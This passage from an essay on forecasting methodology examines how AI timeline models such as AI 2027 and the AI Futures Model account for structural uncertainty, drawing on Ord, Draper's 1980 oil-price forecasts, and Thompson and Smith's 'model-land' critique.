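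This is encouraging for error-based widths, but the calculation applies errors from forecasts of technology costs to METR's time horizon, which isn't a cost and grew faster than any of the 53 technologies improved. The noise figure is therefore itself an extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no significant improvement over their full records, such as nuclear electricity. A forecaster partway through one of those records could not have known to exclude it. The measured errors therefore probably understate the risk that progress stalls, and even among the remaining technologies, progress tended to be slower than predicted in the longest-range forecasts. The errors also don't cover doubt about whether any time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

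In *The Validation Crisis*, Saks (2026) borrows a different correction from finance, which widens an interval according to how many versions of a model the forecaster may have tried before publishing one. Saks predicted that the method would widen the interval of one prominent AI forecast by a factor of at least 2.3, but the calculated factor was 1.285. Forecasters seldom disclose how many versions they tried, so this method also requires a guess at that number.

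### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were concerned with catastrophes to which experts assign tiny probabilities. They pointed out that such a figure is the probability of the event if the experts' argument is sound. With X for the event, A for a sound argument and ¬A for a flawed one,

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

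Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Ord and his colleagues noted that the correction hardly matters when the stated probability is moderate. A timeline's median is the date by which the model gives the event a 50% probability, and the correction is unlikely to change that probability much. For example, if a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the model's equations are wrong, and would put the probability at 40% in that case, the corrected probability is 48%.

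But timeline models also produce low probabilities, and doubts about them are far larger than one in a thousand. The August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that its authors inferred from METR's assessment in November. If they had put 20% on the equations being wrong, and 25% on such a speed-up in that case, the sum would have been

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 25% = 8.2%

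which doubles the original figure. This would not have predicted the speed-up, but it would have made it less of a surprise.

Cotra effectively applies a version of the formula by assigning 10% to "none of the six" hypotheses, with P(X | ¬A) set to zero for any date before 2100. Her overall probability of nearly 80% by 2100 therefore implies about 89% if the framework is right. Raising the 10% to 25%, which she also considered defensible, would lower the overall probability to 67%. Keeping it at 10% but assuming a 50% chance of arrival by 2100 if the framework is wrong would raise the overall probability to about 85%. The forecast can depend as much on what the forecaster expects if the model is wrong as on how likely the model is to be wrong, and neither can be estimated from the model itself.

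Ord and colleagues considered the usual division into model and parameter uncertainty too crude, because it leaves out arithmetic mistakes and failures of background theory. They divided soundness into three parts instead:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

An argument is sound only if its theory is adequate, the model built on that theory is adequate, and the calculations are correct. The AI 2027 timelines model had a problem with each. Its theory assumed that time horizons measure what makes a good AI researcher, its model made no allowance for diminishing returns, and its research multiplier was miscalculated. Even with a 90% chance of being right on each count, the chance of being right on all three is only 73%.

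Calculation errors deserve more attention than they usually get. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found flaws in roughly 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and transcription. A reviewer can often find these errors, unlike the other two kinds, by rebuilding the calculation independently, as titotal did.

### Whether leaving out structure always makes a forecast too narrow

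Draper wrote that ignoring structural uncertainty often leads to intervals that are too narrow, but there are several ways this can fail to happen.

A modeller who doubts a model's equations may already have widened the input ranges to compensate. Lifland's very wide range for the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs surely includes some doubt about whether the horizon measures the right thing. Adding a discrepancy term for the same doubt would count it twice.

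A mixture can also be narrower than its widest member, as the first worked example showed for a 16-hour target. Moss describes a forecaster who believes in accelerating growth and has no preference between the quadratic and power-law curves. An equal mixture of those two has a standard deviation of 12.2 months, slightly less than the 12.5 of the power law alone. In general, if two equally weighted curves have variances V₁ and V₂, with V₁ the larger, and their means are a distance D apart, the mixture is narrower than the wider curve whenever

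D² < 2 × (V₁ − V₂)

Given these two candidates, the power-law forecast alone would have slightly overstated the uncertainty, because the means are six months apart, which is below the threshold of about eight months.

Some models don't belong in the mixture. The best AIs have already passed the ceiling of Ge and colleagues' sigmoid, so giving it a 20% weight today would make the forecast wider and worse. Draper advised adding a structure only if it would be probable after seeing the data and would also change the prediction substantially.

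A forecast can also have the right width but the wrong centre. Suppose a forecaster uses only Moss's linear curve but, out of caution, widens its standard deviation from 7 months to 17, to match the mixture's. The widened forecast gives a 14% chance of reaching a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030, while the mixture gives a 52% chance because it is centred 19 months earlier.

Draper's oil price example shows both kinds of error in a forecast whose outcome is known. In 1980, a working group at Stanford University collected predictions from ten econometric models. Under the group's reference scenario, the predictions for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel, and their spread implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Governments and companies had invested an estimated $500 billion worldwide based on forecasts like these.

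Draper rebuilt the forecast from information available in 1980, adding the working group's 11 other scenarios and an allowance for each model's prediction error. The standard deviation rose to about $30. Roughly 40% of the variance came from the scenarios, 40% from the choice of model and 20% from prediction error. The 1st percentile was $14 and the 99th was $187.

The actual price still fell just outside the widened interval. The median stayed at $39, and the mean moved further from the actual price, to $46. Most of the added width was toward higher prices, because two scenarios in which OPEC's production capacity collapsed had average prices of $82 and $121. The most optimistic scenario averaged $29 and had a weight of only 4%.

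Draper argued that the wider forecast would still have been useful, since investors who took it seriously would have hedged much more. That seems right, but widening a forecast can do little more than this. The correction made a price of $13 look very unlikely rather than practically impossible. The forecasters would have needed a better idea of what was going to happen to oil to expect that price.

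### Models that nobody has written down

All these methods spread probability over possibilities that someone has described, or over errors like those of the past. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, explain why not knowing a model's structure is a deeper problem than not knowing an input. Analysts know how to spread probability over the values of an unknown number, but an unknown structure is a function, and there is no obvious way to spread probability over all the functions that might be true. They also see no clear reason to treat a collection of imperfect models as a sample from which to estimate probabilities.

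Thompson and Smith call an important event that a model cannot simulate a "Big Surprise". For example, many central banks used economic models with no financial sector before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, which may have made a banking collapse impossible inside the models. A Big Surprise invalidates a model's probabilities rather than updating them in the ordinary way, because they all depended on the model being right. Thompson and Smith doubt that adding the missing mechanism after each surprise makes the next forecast trustworthy.

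Thompson and Smith object mainly to reading the frequencies in a simulation as probabilities in the world. Anyone who says an event has a 30% chance because it happened in 30% of the runs is making an expert judgement, knowingly or not, that the model's structure is perfect. Thompson and Smith describe two ways to avoid this assumption. For "weather-like" tasks, where the same model makes many forecasts that soon resolve, forecasters can measure how often it fails. For "climate-like" tasks, where the event lies far beyond the useful life of the model, experts have to say how they think the model relates to reality and how likely a Big Surprise is. The IPCC made this kind of judgement when it lowered its confidence in its models' range for future warming.

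Forecasting METR's next measurement is fairly close to the weather-like case, but forecasting the date of an Automated Coder is clearly climate-like. The AI 2027 timelines model gave an 80% interval that covered nearly 14 years, and its makers replaced the model after about eight months.

In the debate over titotal's critique, one participant wanted a wide ensemble that included models in which progress slows or stops and gave very little weight to the AI 2027 model. Another replied that planners still need at least a vague idea of how likely the various outcomes are, and that titotal had not said how probable AGI by 2030 was.

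The mixture of Moss's curves suggests that the importance of including stalled progress depends on the decision. Putting 20% on "never" lowers the chance of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2028 only from 8% to 6%, which would change few people's preparations for an early arrival. It lowers the chance by the end of 2030 from 52% to 42%, and the 90th percentile, previously in 2032, no longer has a date. Someone planning for the 2040s therefore needs the ensemble to include stalled progress far more than someone planning for the next two years does. Using an ensemble still requires someone to choose probabilities, such as the 20% here.

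Thompson and Smith would not dispute that last point, because their second way out also ends in an expert's probability. They object to relying on a misleading forecast merely because it is the best available, and they want the expert to state the model's limits along with the probability. Lifland and Jurkovic came close to this by giving all-things-considered dates as well as simulated ones. The gap between the two is a rough public estimate of how wrong they thought the model was, and people can compare it with the outcome if the milestone arrives.
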